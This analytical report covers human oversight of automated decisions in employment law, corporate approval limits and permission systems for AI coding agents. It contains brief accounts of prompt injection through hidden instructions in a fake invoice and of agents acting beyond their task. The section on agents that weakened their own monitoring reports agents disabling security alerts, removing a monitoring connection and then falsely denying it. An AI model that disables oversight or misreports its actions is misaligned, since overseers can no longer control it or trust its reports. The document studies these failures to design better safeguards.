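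Amendments also removed independent contractors and the "deactivation" of accounts from SB 947. The bill would therefore not cover a driver like Normandin, who delivered for Amazon as a contractor, but the European directive would. A union can also waive SB 947 in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

California has a separate test in its privacy regulations, which larger businesses must follow for automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The regulations apply when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If nobody meets all three conditions, the business generally has to let people opt out of the automated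 process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. So a Californian employer may need to satisfy two definitions of human review, and the privacy definition is harder to meet if the reviewer looks only at the software's own data.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" an important decision about someone's job, loan, home or health care, among other things. Software does this when its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law doesn't cover routine scheduling, but it appears to cover decisions to end someone's employment.

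An employer could easily claim that its managers saw a score and ignored it. The state's attorney general addressed this in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. If software produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer looks at it before or while deciding, the rules presume that the output influenced the decision unless the employer produces evidence that it did not.

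*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes what can count as evidence of a human decision. The person who decided should have made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is automated decision-making technology). They should also have had enough time, expertise in the subject, and the authority to conduct their own review.

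The rules illustrate this with a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but records of the interviews and samples would probably rebut it. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

Another kind of evidence is that the employer "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output". This is reasonable evidence that a person considered the decision, but it doesn't help a reviewer who looked carefully and agreed with the output. If employers came to rely on it, they would also have a reason to overrule good recommendations occasionally, just to have disagreements on record.

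If the presumption stands, the dismissal is still lawful under the act, but the employee gains some rights. The employer must explain within 30 days what part the software played. The employee can also ask for a human review, which the employer must confirm within 10 days and finish within 45. AI may not assist with the review. The statute requires a reviewer who can override the decision, has suitable training, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". But employers must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the new rules set out when a company may decline a request.

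An employer that rebuts the presumption does not have to give the employee a second review under this law. That makes sense if the first review was real, since a person has already considered the evidence. It also gives employers a good reason to conduct a real first review, or at least to produce records that make it look real.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that the rules are not yet final and that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a ruling in the AI company xAI's challenge to the law. Only the attorney general can bring cases, and companies will have 60 days to correct a violation.

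### One dismissal under six rules

Suppose the warehouse's software counts how many items each packer scans. The target is 90 an hour, one packer has averaged 80 for three weeks, and the software recommends dismissing her. A shift manager spends half a minute comparing the recommendation with her weekly scan counts, sees that they match, and clicks "approve". He could have refused, but he has approved all of the last 200 recommendations. He doesn't speak to her, so he never learns that her scanner misses one item in five and that she has been packing 100 an hour.

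| Rule | What the result depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Whether the manager's involvement was meaningful | An automated decision. It is lawful only under an exception, and she can usually contest it |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Whether the employer gave oversight to a competent, trained person with authority | Lawful if it did, even though he approved carelessly |
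| Platform work directive | Whether a human being took the decision | It doesn't cover a warehouse employee. A courier could argue that a click is not a decision |
| California's SB 947, from July 2027 | Whether a person corroborated the software's output | Probably lawful with a written notice, if the scan counts are enough corroboration |
| California's privacy regulations, from January 2027 | Whether a person analysed the output and other relevant information | Probably no human involvement, so she can opt out or appeal |
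| Colorado's law, from January 2027 | Whether the employer can prove an independent review | It can't, so she gets an explanation and can ask for a human review |

The manager's check may be enough under SB 947, even though it was worthless because the scan counts came from the broken scanner. Article 22 and the Colorado law give the worker a way to tell someone about the scanner, but in Colorado the employer could dismiss her first and hear about it six weeks later.

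If the manager had watched her work for an hour or asked her why her rate was low, he would have found the fault and probably would not have dismissed her. If he had found no fault and dismissed her anyway, every rule in the table would probably treat the decision as his, provided he kept a record. Andon Labs would have had a similar advantage, because its staff already knew about the worker's lateness when they asked their AI agent for a view.

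### The override that Amazon described

In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise. A former employee at a Baltimore warehouse had complained of unlawful dismissal, and Amazon answered that it had dismissed the worker for low productivity. The lawyer wrote that the company's system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". The Verge published the letter in April 2019 and reported that the warehouse had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for low productivity in about a year. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process.

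Both statements can be true. A supervisor who is allowed to cancel a dismissal has formal authority over it, but if the system issues dismissals unless somebody objects, it has real authority over every dismissal that goes unchallenged. Amazon's reply did not settle how much authority the supervisors really had. That would require knowing how often they objected and what happened to them when they did.

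The letter also shows why employers' descriptions of their own systems should be read with care. An employer accused of retaliation benefits from saying that no supervisor chose the worker, because a program that only counts scans can't select someone for having complained. If the claim is under Article 22, it helps the employer to say that supervisors were in charge, and the same process could support either description.

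The large warehouse in Baltimore probably had time to look into every dismissal, since three hundred in a year is little more than one each working day. Elsewhere, cases have gone through too fast for anyone to review them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that matched treatments to diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account and said the program made simple payments faster.

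The rate at which reviewers override software limits how many of its mistakes they can have caught. From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, and did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. If the program was wrong about 5 per cent of people, the clerks corrected at most 12 per cent of its mistakes. If it was wrong about 1 per cent, they may have corrected more than half. A low override rate can mean that reviewers are careless or that the software is rarely wrong, so anyone judging a review process by its overrides also needs an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong.

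### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

In 2022, Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required that human involvement be "meaningful". Green objected that nearly all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, while research suggests that they mostly can't. People struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, and often override it in the wrong cases. Such policies can then do harm, because an agency that might have had to abandon a bad algorithm can keep it by adding a reviewer. The reviewer also serves as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when something goes wrong.

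Later experiments mostly support the claim about people's abilities. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
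| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A great deal | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group went wrong more often than not when the suggestion did. These were specialists looking directly at the evidence, which is much more than the shift manager had. (A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because some categories are close together.)

Reviewers of job applications do no better. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 kinds of job. With no AI, or with an unbiased one, they picked white and non-white candidates about equally often. With a severely biased AI, they followed its recommendations in around 90 per cent of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters. But that year the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in Italy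 and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions, and found they were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one built to be fair.

Human review may not prevent discrimination by hiring software. A reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time can hardly notice that the software prefers one group, because the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases. An auditor could find it by comparing the results in a spreadsheet, without looking at individual applicants.

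The problem may have less to do with machines than these studies suggest. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in 2023, one of them with Dutch civil servants, in which people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. A manager who approves a deputy's recommendation to dismiss someone may be deferring just as much, and the law seldom treats that as a lack of human decision, although the deputy, unlike an algorithm, has usually met the worker.

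Human review can also make the decisions of good software worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone when they were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the AI must be the better of the two more often now. When it is, a law requiring human review will tend to lower accuracy unless the reviewer contributes something the software lacks.

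### What a real review needs

A review corrects a mistake only if the reviewer examines the case, has information that could reveal the mistake, recognises it, and then overrules the software. So the share of mistakes that reviewers correct is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps went well:

share corrected = examines × could see it × recognises it × overrules

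Suppose a reviewer properly examines 90 per cent of the cases, has information that would reveal 80 per cent of the mistakes in them, recognises 80 per cent of those, and acts on 90 per cent of what they recognise. They correct about 52 per cent of the mistakes. If they see only the data the software used, and this reveals 40 per cent of the mistakes, the figure falls to 26 per cent. If they also act on only half of what they recognise, because disagreeing means an awkward meeting, it falls to 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, but because the rates multiply, doing well at three of the steps can't make up for doing very badly at the fourth. The packer's manager, for example, might have studied the scan counts for hours and still not found the broken scanner.

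Each step depends on something the employer controls. Examining a case takes time, and a rule that requires review without limiting the caseload lets the employer decide how much time a manager gets. A manager with 300 approvals to get through in four hours has 48 seconds for each. Colorado's rules make time part of the evidence. SB 947 and the AI Act don't mention time, although an overseer with 48 seconds per case could argue that the employer hasn't provided the "necessary support".

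A reviewer most needs separate information when the mistake is in the data. For a dismissal, this would normally include the worker's own account, which the reviewer can most easily get by asking. It also matters whether the reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, and those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to end up agreeing with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Deciding first makes a reviewer more independent, but this improves the review only if the reviewer is competent.

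Competence means knowing both the work and the software. A supervisor who has packed boxes knows that scanners fail, while an analyst in another city may understand the scoring formula but never consider that. The AI Act's training duty focuses on the system, while Colorado's rules focus on expertise in the subject. The mammography results suggest that subject knowledge helps a good deal but isn't enough by itself.

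People must be able to use their power to refuse in practice. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had to give reasons only for disagreeing with the software. In such cases, an employer could require reasons for agreeing as well. The platform work directive addresses the same problem by banning punishment of people who override the software, and few other rules offer similar protection.

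An employer can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A company could likewise add 50 recommendations it knows are wrong to a manager's queue over a year, and cancel any the manager approves. If the manager stopped only five, the company would know that its human oversight was mostly nominal. Green similarly proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and let the public examine that evidence. None of the six rules requires this.

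Better AI will probably make such reviews less effective. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent. A manager whose software is wrong once in a thousand dismissals may go years without seeing a mistake, and will find it hard to keep looking for one.

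Letting workers contest a decision loses less of its value as software improves. The packer knows that her scanner is broken and has every reason to say so. Her objection lets the reviewer concentrate on one case instead of checking thousands that are fine. It also provides information that even very accurate software would lack if nobody had recorded the fault. But many people never object. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against its program's refusals. An employer that wanted a real review of a decision as serious as a dismissal would have to ask the worker for her side before deciding.

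## Approval limits and chains of command in organisations

A firm may require a warehouse manager to get the finance director's signature on a £20,000 order. This is the firm's own rule rather than a legal requirement, so the firm could change it at any time to let software sign. Whether it should depends on the rule's purpose. Firms mostly wrote their approval rules to guard against human failings such as greed, haste and overconfidence. AI agents share some of these failings and have a few others.

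### Limits, second signatures and separate duties

The most common rule is a spending limit that rises with rank. For example, a supervisor might be able to approve orders up to £500, a manager up to £5,000 and the finance director up to £50,000. These limits cap what the firm can lose through one person's bad judgement before somebody else reviews the spending. They also send large commitments to someone with a wider view. A supervisor may be right that the warehouse needs a new forklift but not know that the firm plans to close the warehouse.

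Employees can get round a limit by splitting a £9,000 order into two of £4,500, so auditors look for orders just below the limit. An AI agent might do the same without any dishonesty if it is told to have the stock by Friday and large orders have to wait for a signature. A weekly cap on the agent's spending with each supplier would be harder to get round.

Two-person approval means that one person's mistake or dishonesty isn't enough to send the money. If two people each overlook 10 per cent of bad payments, and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent will get past both. But the second signature adds nothing if both people share a misunderstanding. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. All three people who handled the payment had misunderstood the same setting in the bank's software.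 Two copies of one AI model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a firm that used one to check the other would get less protection than two independent checks would give.

Many firms also have different people request, approve and pay for things. Someone who did all three could invent a supplier, approve its invoices and pay himself. Nick Leeson traded for Barings Bank in Singapore and also ran the office that settled his trades, which let him hide his losses. They reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed in February 1995. Separating the duties makes fraud harder because the fraudster needs an accomplice, who may refuse or report him.

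An AI agent has no use for stolen money, but a thief could trick it. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the "confused deputy", a program with valid permissions that an outsider manipulates into misusing them. A fake invoice with hidden instructions might get past an agent that orders, approves and pays. Splitting those tasks among three programs with separate permissions would give the firm three chances to stop it. So the case for separating duties is at least as strong for software as for people.

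None of these rules needs a human approver. A person is useful as a second approver because people and AI models tend to make different mistakes, and because an employee who approves a fraudulent payment could lose their job over it. (Officers who must personally certify the accounts also have their own reasons to want a colleague's name on each approval.)

### Orders that people will accept

Giving someone a place in the chain of command doesn't guarantee that others will obey them. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. He thought people accept an order when they understand it, can carry it out, and believe it fits the organisation's purpose and their own interests. Each employee has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they follow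 without asking whether they should.

In the economist Herbert Simon's 1951 definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote, a boss has authority over a worker who lets the boss choose what the worker does from a given set of actions. Simon called this set the area of acceptance. A packer may not care whether she clears aisle 7 or aisle 4, but she may grumble about working on Sunday and refuse to falsify the stock count.

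A firm therefore can't give software authority just by announcing it. If packers will let the software choose the aisle but ignore a formal warning from it, the firm needs a manager to issue the warnings, even if the software writes them. This practical reason for keeping a person in the chain would disappear if packers came to accept warnings from software.

An AI agent that takes orders also has a zone of indifference. According to Tomašev and colleagues, its training and standing instructions set the limits, and it complies with almost anything inside them. They worry about long chains of agents in which each passes on a slightly distorted request. A director might ask for cheaper bottled water, a planning agent turn this into a 20 per cent cut in cost, and a buying agent then choose a supplier with no safety certificate. A human buyer would probably have asked the director first. Tomašev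 and colleagues want agents to question requests that are technically allowed but ambiguous, or to ask a person to confirm them, although an agent that did this too often would become a nuisance.

### When the software knows more than the boss

In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, a boss and a subordinate have to choose one of several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. At least one would be very bad for the firm, so a boss who hasn't studied them won't pick one at random.

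The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss knows, she picks the best one for the firm, which earns a profit of *B*. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite, which earns the firm a fraction α of *B* on average. The closer α is to 1, the more their interests coincide. The boss accepts his proposal because she has nothing better to put in its place. If neither of them knows, they do nothing. Before the cost of studying the projects, the firm can expect:

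profit = *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*

Suppose the projects are supply contracts, the best is worth £100,000, and the subordinate is a piece of software. The manager can evaluate the contracts 30 per cent of the time, the software can do so 90 per cent of the time, and α is 0.8. The firm can expect £30,000 from the manager's choices and £50,400 from the software's. The manager signs every contract but makes the choice only 30 per cent of the time. The software makes it 63 per cent of the time, and in the other 7 per cent there is no contract.

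In the model, if the manager studies the contracts more closely and raises her chance of understanding them by one percentage point, she adds 1 per cent of (1 − α*e*)*B*, which is £280 here. If better software raises *e* to 0.99 and α to 0.98, the gain falls to about £30. She then has little reason to study the contracts and can sensibly sign whatever the software proposes, so real authority moves to the software without anyone changing the rules.

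Aghion and Tirole also explain why a boss might give up formal authority, but their reasons apply poorly to AI. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to study possible projects, so a boss who promises not to interfere gets more effort from him. People also like to control matters that affect them, and may accept lower pay in return. Purchasing software, however, performs the same when a manager can overrule it, and it has no salary to lower in exchange for control. A firm can therefore keep the right to overrule its software without these disadvantages, which helps explain why formal authority stays with people even where they rarely use it.

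That right is useful even to a manager who hasn't studied the contracts. In a variant of the model, the boss can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate proves it isn't the one that would lose money. Similarly, a manager with three hundred orders to approve could refuse any that lacked a stock count.

The model assumes that the boss knows how closely the subordinate's interests match her own. A manager may be wrong about this when the subordinate is software, for instance if it has learned to favour suppliers whose websites are easy to use.

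### What happens to the people who used to decide

Letting software decide may also stop people from learning what the firm needs them to know. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans examine a boss who can give a decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices match the boss's interests better, but the employee will study the options only if given enough reason to. When the boss needs the employee to study them, she is more likely to leave the decision with the employee, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

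A simple example shows how a firm might prefer a worse AI. A buyer can research suppliers before each order. The research takes effort that she values at £30, and she gets satisfaction worth £50 if she ends up making the choice. The software chooses whenever it has enough data and otherwise leaves the choice to her, but she has to do the research before she knows whether the choice will be hers. An order is worth £1,000 to the firm if the software chooses, £900 if the buyer chooses after doing the research, and £400 if she guesses.

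| Share of orders the software can judge | Does the buyer do the research? | Average value of an order |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | £900 |
| 30% | Yes | £930 |
| 70% | No | £820 |
| 95% | No | £970 |

If software can judge 70 per cent of orders, the buyer does no research because it would matter too seldom to be worth her trouble, and the firm does worse than with no software. If the software can judge 95 per cent, she still does no research, but this does little harm because so few orders depend on her. The need to keep people interested is therefore a good reason to leave decisions with them while AI is fairly good, but not once it is very good.

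The firm in the last row would still be in trouble if the software failed for a month, because nobody would know the suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, to preserve their skills. In this example, that would cost the firm £100, the difference between a £1,000 order and a £900 one.

### When a review is worth its cost

A firm that wants a person to approve only some decisions has to choose a limit. Reviewing a decision is worthwhile when:

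chance of error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss > cost of the review

Suppose the software makes a mistake in 1 per cent of orders, a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and a review costs $20. Catching one mistake then costs an average of $4,000 ($20 ÷ 0.01 ÷ 0.5), so people should review an order only if a mistake in it would cost more than that.

| | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Review is worthwhile above |
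|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 50% | $4,000 |
| Better software | 0.1% | 50% | $40,000 |
| Tired reviewer | 1% | 5% | $40,000 |
| Better software and a tired reviewer | 0.1% | 5% | $400,000 |

A reviewer could realistically catch only 5 per cent of mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which paid testers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

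Better software and tired reviewers raise the limit by the same amount, but only better software reduces the firm's losses. Take an order in which a mistake would cost $30,000. With the original software, the firm loses an average of $300 on each such order if nobody reviews it. A fresh reviewer costs $20 per order and prevents $150 of that loss. A tired reviewer prevents only $15, so the review isn't worth paying for, and the firm still loses $300. With the better software, the average loss without review is only $30, which the firm can reasonably ignore.

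A firm with tired reviewers should try sending them fewer cases, or find another check, before it raises its approval limit. Reviewers may also become less alert as the software improves, because mistakes become rare.

Under this rule, some work would still need approval even with better software. Even in the last row of the table, a $20 review of a contract that could lose $10 million would save $500 on average. The firm could afford to have someone spend a morning on the contract, and that person would probably catch more than 5 per cent of mistakes.

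The rule leaves out the cost of good orders that a reviewer wrongly delays. If reviewers delayed 2 per cent of good orders, at a cost of $100 each, the original limit would rise from $4,000 to about $4,400. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved fewer unsafe requests from AI agents when they could see the relevant history. A summary of the requested action's consequences seemed to help further, though people who had it also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw only a log. A confident but mistaken summary could mislead reviewers, so the researchers want every claim in it to link to evidence reviewers can inspect.

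### How firms set approval for AI agents

Programming agents provide the best evidence of how such limits work because they ask for permission so often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement with three levels. The agent may do routine and reversible things, such as reading files, without asking. Before taking a riskier action, it tells the user and allows a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. For anything expensive or irreversible, it waits for approval.

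The middle level resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate may start a project without permission and the boss can stop it later. Stopping it involves some loss, so the boss does so only when the project is bad enough. This arrangement suits drafting an email better than making a bank transfer.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving AI agents standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. In fields such as health care, an agent would get permission only for the current task and only until it ended, with a person's approval where appropriate. Agents without a good record would have lower caps on the value of their transactions, much as a new supervisor has a lower spending limit than an experienced one. An agent that delegated work to another would pass on only the permissions the work required. A sudden drop in an agent's reputation would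 automatically cancel its permissions.

Companies can stop their own staff from loosening these rules. OpenAI (2026) says its administrators set some requirements for its programming agent, Codex, that users can't override. Where users have more freedom, many stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some of them were evidently still watching and stepped in when something went wrong.

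Other users seem to have got tired of being asked. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests a feature in which software learns what to approve automatically from what the user has always approved. This could give permanent permission for actions that the user approved only out of tired habit.

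Letting users write their own rules doesn't solve the problem either. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents working under such rules carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task. For 133 of them, the users' rules told the agent to ask first, and the users approved the action when asked. The other 15 ran automatically.

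The requests themselves are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files, and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports had both problems.)

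### Whether human approval has become a bottleneck

AI companies now argue that asking people to approve each action is slow and does little good. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced most human approvals in Codex with a second AI agent. In an illustrative example of 10,000 actions, Codex could carry out 9,280 within limits the user had already set. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

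At 30 seconds each, 720 approvals would take a person six hours. If that person noticed bad actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did on average, he or she would stop about one of the seven. The work may be delayed by more than six hours, because an agent that stops for permission at midnight waits until morning. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for authorisation.

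Anthropic's own test supports them. The 1,053 testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and an automatic check caught 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the automatic check missed, so adding their reviews would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Anthropic has made the automatic check the default for many users, and says that teams using it complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Those teams chose to use it, however, and may have been more productive anyway.

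Both companies sell these agents and profit when people use them more. Anthropic's testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. But people seem to be careless with real work too, since users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a careful person would also approve the great majority, but would not have missed 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands.

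The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A rejected plan was not necessarily dangerous, since people often have opinions about how to do a job, but they still appear to use much more judgement over a plan than over a single command. This suggests asking people to approve an agent's plan and leaving most of the steps to an automatic check.

People would keep formal authority under such an arrangement. OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the reviewing agent can approve a request but can't widen the limits that made the request necessary. The finance director's £5,000 rule for the stock system works the same way.

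The argument is much weaker for decisions that are rare and expensive. A warehouse that signs two large contracts a year would save little time by letting software approve them. The automatic check also missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Automatic checks protect a firm only if the agents can't turn them off. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On 3 October, an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team. Somebody had earlier told it not to send messages during a search, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second case, discovered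 on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed its connection to a monitoring system, then told the user that it had not.

Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring and took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI says this may be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The cases arose in internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

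The agents misjudged what people had authorised. If a supervisor tells a warehouse worker to keep quiet during a stock count, the worker doesn't conclude that he may disconnect the fire alarm. He also knows that the supervisor has no authority to permit it. Similarly, the person who gives an agent a coding task may have no authority to exempt it from the company's security monitoring, so even that person's explicit approval would not have been enough.

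Asking users to approve such changes would therefore be a poor remedy, and a user who approves nearly everything might well approve these too. It would be better to apply the rule that Barings neglected and keep an agent's monitoring outside the permissions of both the agent and the person using it. Whoever runs the monitoring should also check the records, since the second agent gave a false answer about what it had done.

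Monitoring can also come too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. If a firm couldn't recover a payment, a person or system other than the requesting agent has to approve it before the money is sent.

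## What people prefer

A firm can quickly change its approval limits, but its managers may not want to give up their decisions, and its staff may not want to take orders from software. Preferences like these could keep authority with people even if AI were better at the work and legally allowed to take over. Someone could easily hold one of these preferences without the others. A manager who likes choosing suppliers wants to keep making that decision herself, while a packer who would hate to have an AI supervisor cares about who gives him orders and judges him. A voter who wants human judges wants them for everybody, including people who would prefer software.

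### Paying to keep a decision

It is hard to test whether people value deciding for its own sake, because someone who keeps a decision may expect to choose better than anyone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate these two motives. People playing a boss could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or leave both choices to a subordinate. Each boss set the minimum effort she would require from the subordinate to give up the decision. At that minimum, keeping the decision and giving it up should have seemed about equally good to her.

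Keeping the decision and giving it up each amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. The researchers later offered the same people both gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no boss or subordinate, and asked how much money each was worth to them. On average, people valued the lottery that matched giving up the decision about 17 per cent more highly. They had therefore required a better gamble before giving up the decision, which in effect meant forgoing some money to keep it.

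The boss's choice also affected the subordinate, so part of that premium may have been for power over someone else. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, measured the value of making a choice that affected only oneself. For each of 1,422 people online, they looked for two lotteries that the person liked equally, then measured how much the person would pay to choose between them instead of letting somebody else choose. Of these people, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose for themselves, even though it should hardly have mattered who chose. Another 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 per cent would pay to avoid choosing. The average premium was 5.2 per cent of what the decision was worth.

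When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average premium fell by half. Part of what people dislike seems to be having another person choose for them. The experiment didn't test handing the choice to an AI. If people see software that makes purchases as more like a coin than a colleague, they may let it decide more readily than they would a person. But unlike a coin, a language model can produce arguments for its choices, so the comparison may not hold.

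People may also keep decisions for themselves to look capable. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. Some workers were told that an evaluator would see how much they relied on the AI, and that the evaluator's feedback could win them more work. These workers followed the recommendations less often, and their performance suffered as a result. This motive would presumably weaken if evaluators came to see using AI as a normal part of the job.

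### What people would hand to an AI agent

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults about tasks in everyday life and at work. Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios, saying how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. In 40.8 per cent of answers they chose "a lot" or the entire task, and in 16.0 per cent they chose none. They most wanted to delegate travel and communication, and least wanted to delegate mental health and emotional support. For tasks at work, they wanted the AI to do the entire task in only 11.1 per cent of answers.

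Those who wanted at least some AI involvement described how the AI should work. One person wanted it to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers see a general preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people keep the important decisions. Yet people explicitly reserved a review, a veto or the final say in only 8.8 per cent of the usable comments. The true share may be much higher, since nobody asked directly about approval and people may have taken it for granted. Still, the survey is better evidence that people would delegate a lot of work than that most would insist on approving the result. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI and were judging imaginary cases.

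*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 US workers who did them. The workers were positive about automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks. The workers and 52 AI experts also rated how much collaboration between worker and AI each task called for. The workers' rating was higher than the experts' on 47.5 per cent of tasks, equal on 26.9 per cent, and lower on the rest.

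The researchers interpret the higher ratings as a desire for more human agency, but workers were rating how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answered "essential" may have wanted control or just expected the AI to fail without help. Doubts about AI's abilities were common. Of the workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI, 45.0 per cent mentioned its accuracy or reliability, 23.0 per cent losing their jobs, and 16.3 per cent its lack of human qualities. Workers in the arts, design and media seemed to value control more for its own sake. They favoured automating only 17.1 per cent of tasks, and several said they wanted to do the creative part themselves.

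Keeping the final say can leave people worse off when the AI is better at the task. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an AI that traded better than people do. The AI suggested offers in one game, commented on the player's own offers in another, and could make offers itself in a third. All three games used the same underlying model. Of the players, 44 per cent preferred the AI that suggested offers and only 19 per cent preferred the one that acted for them. But groups gained significantly more in total only when they could let the AI act. With the other two kinds of help, players often changed or ignored good proposals and went back towards the trades people usually make.

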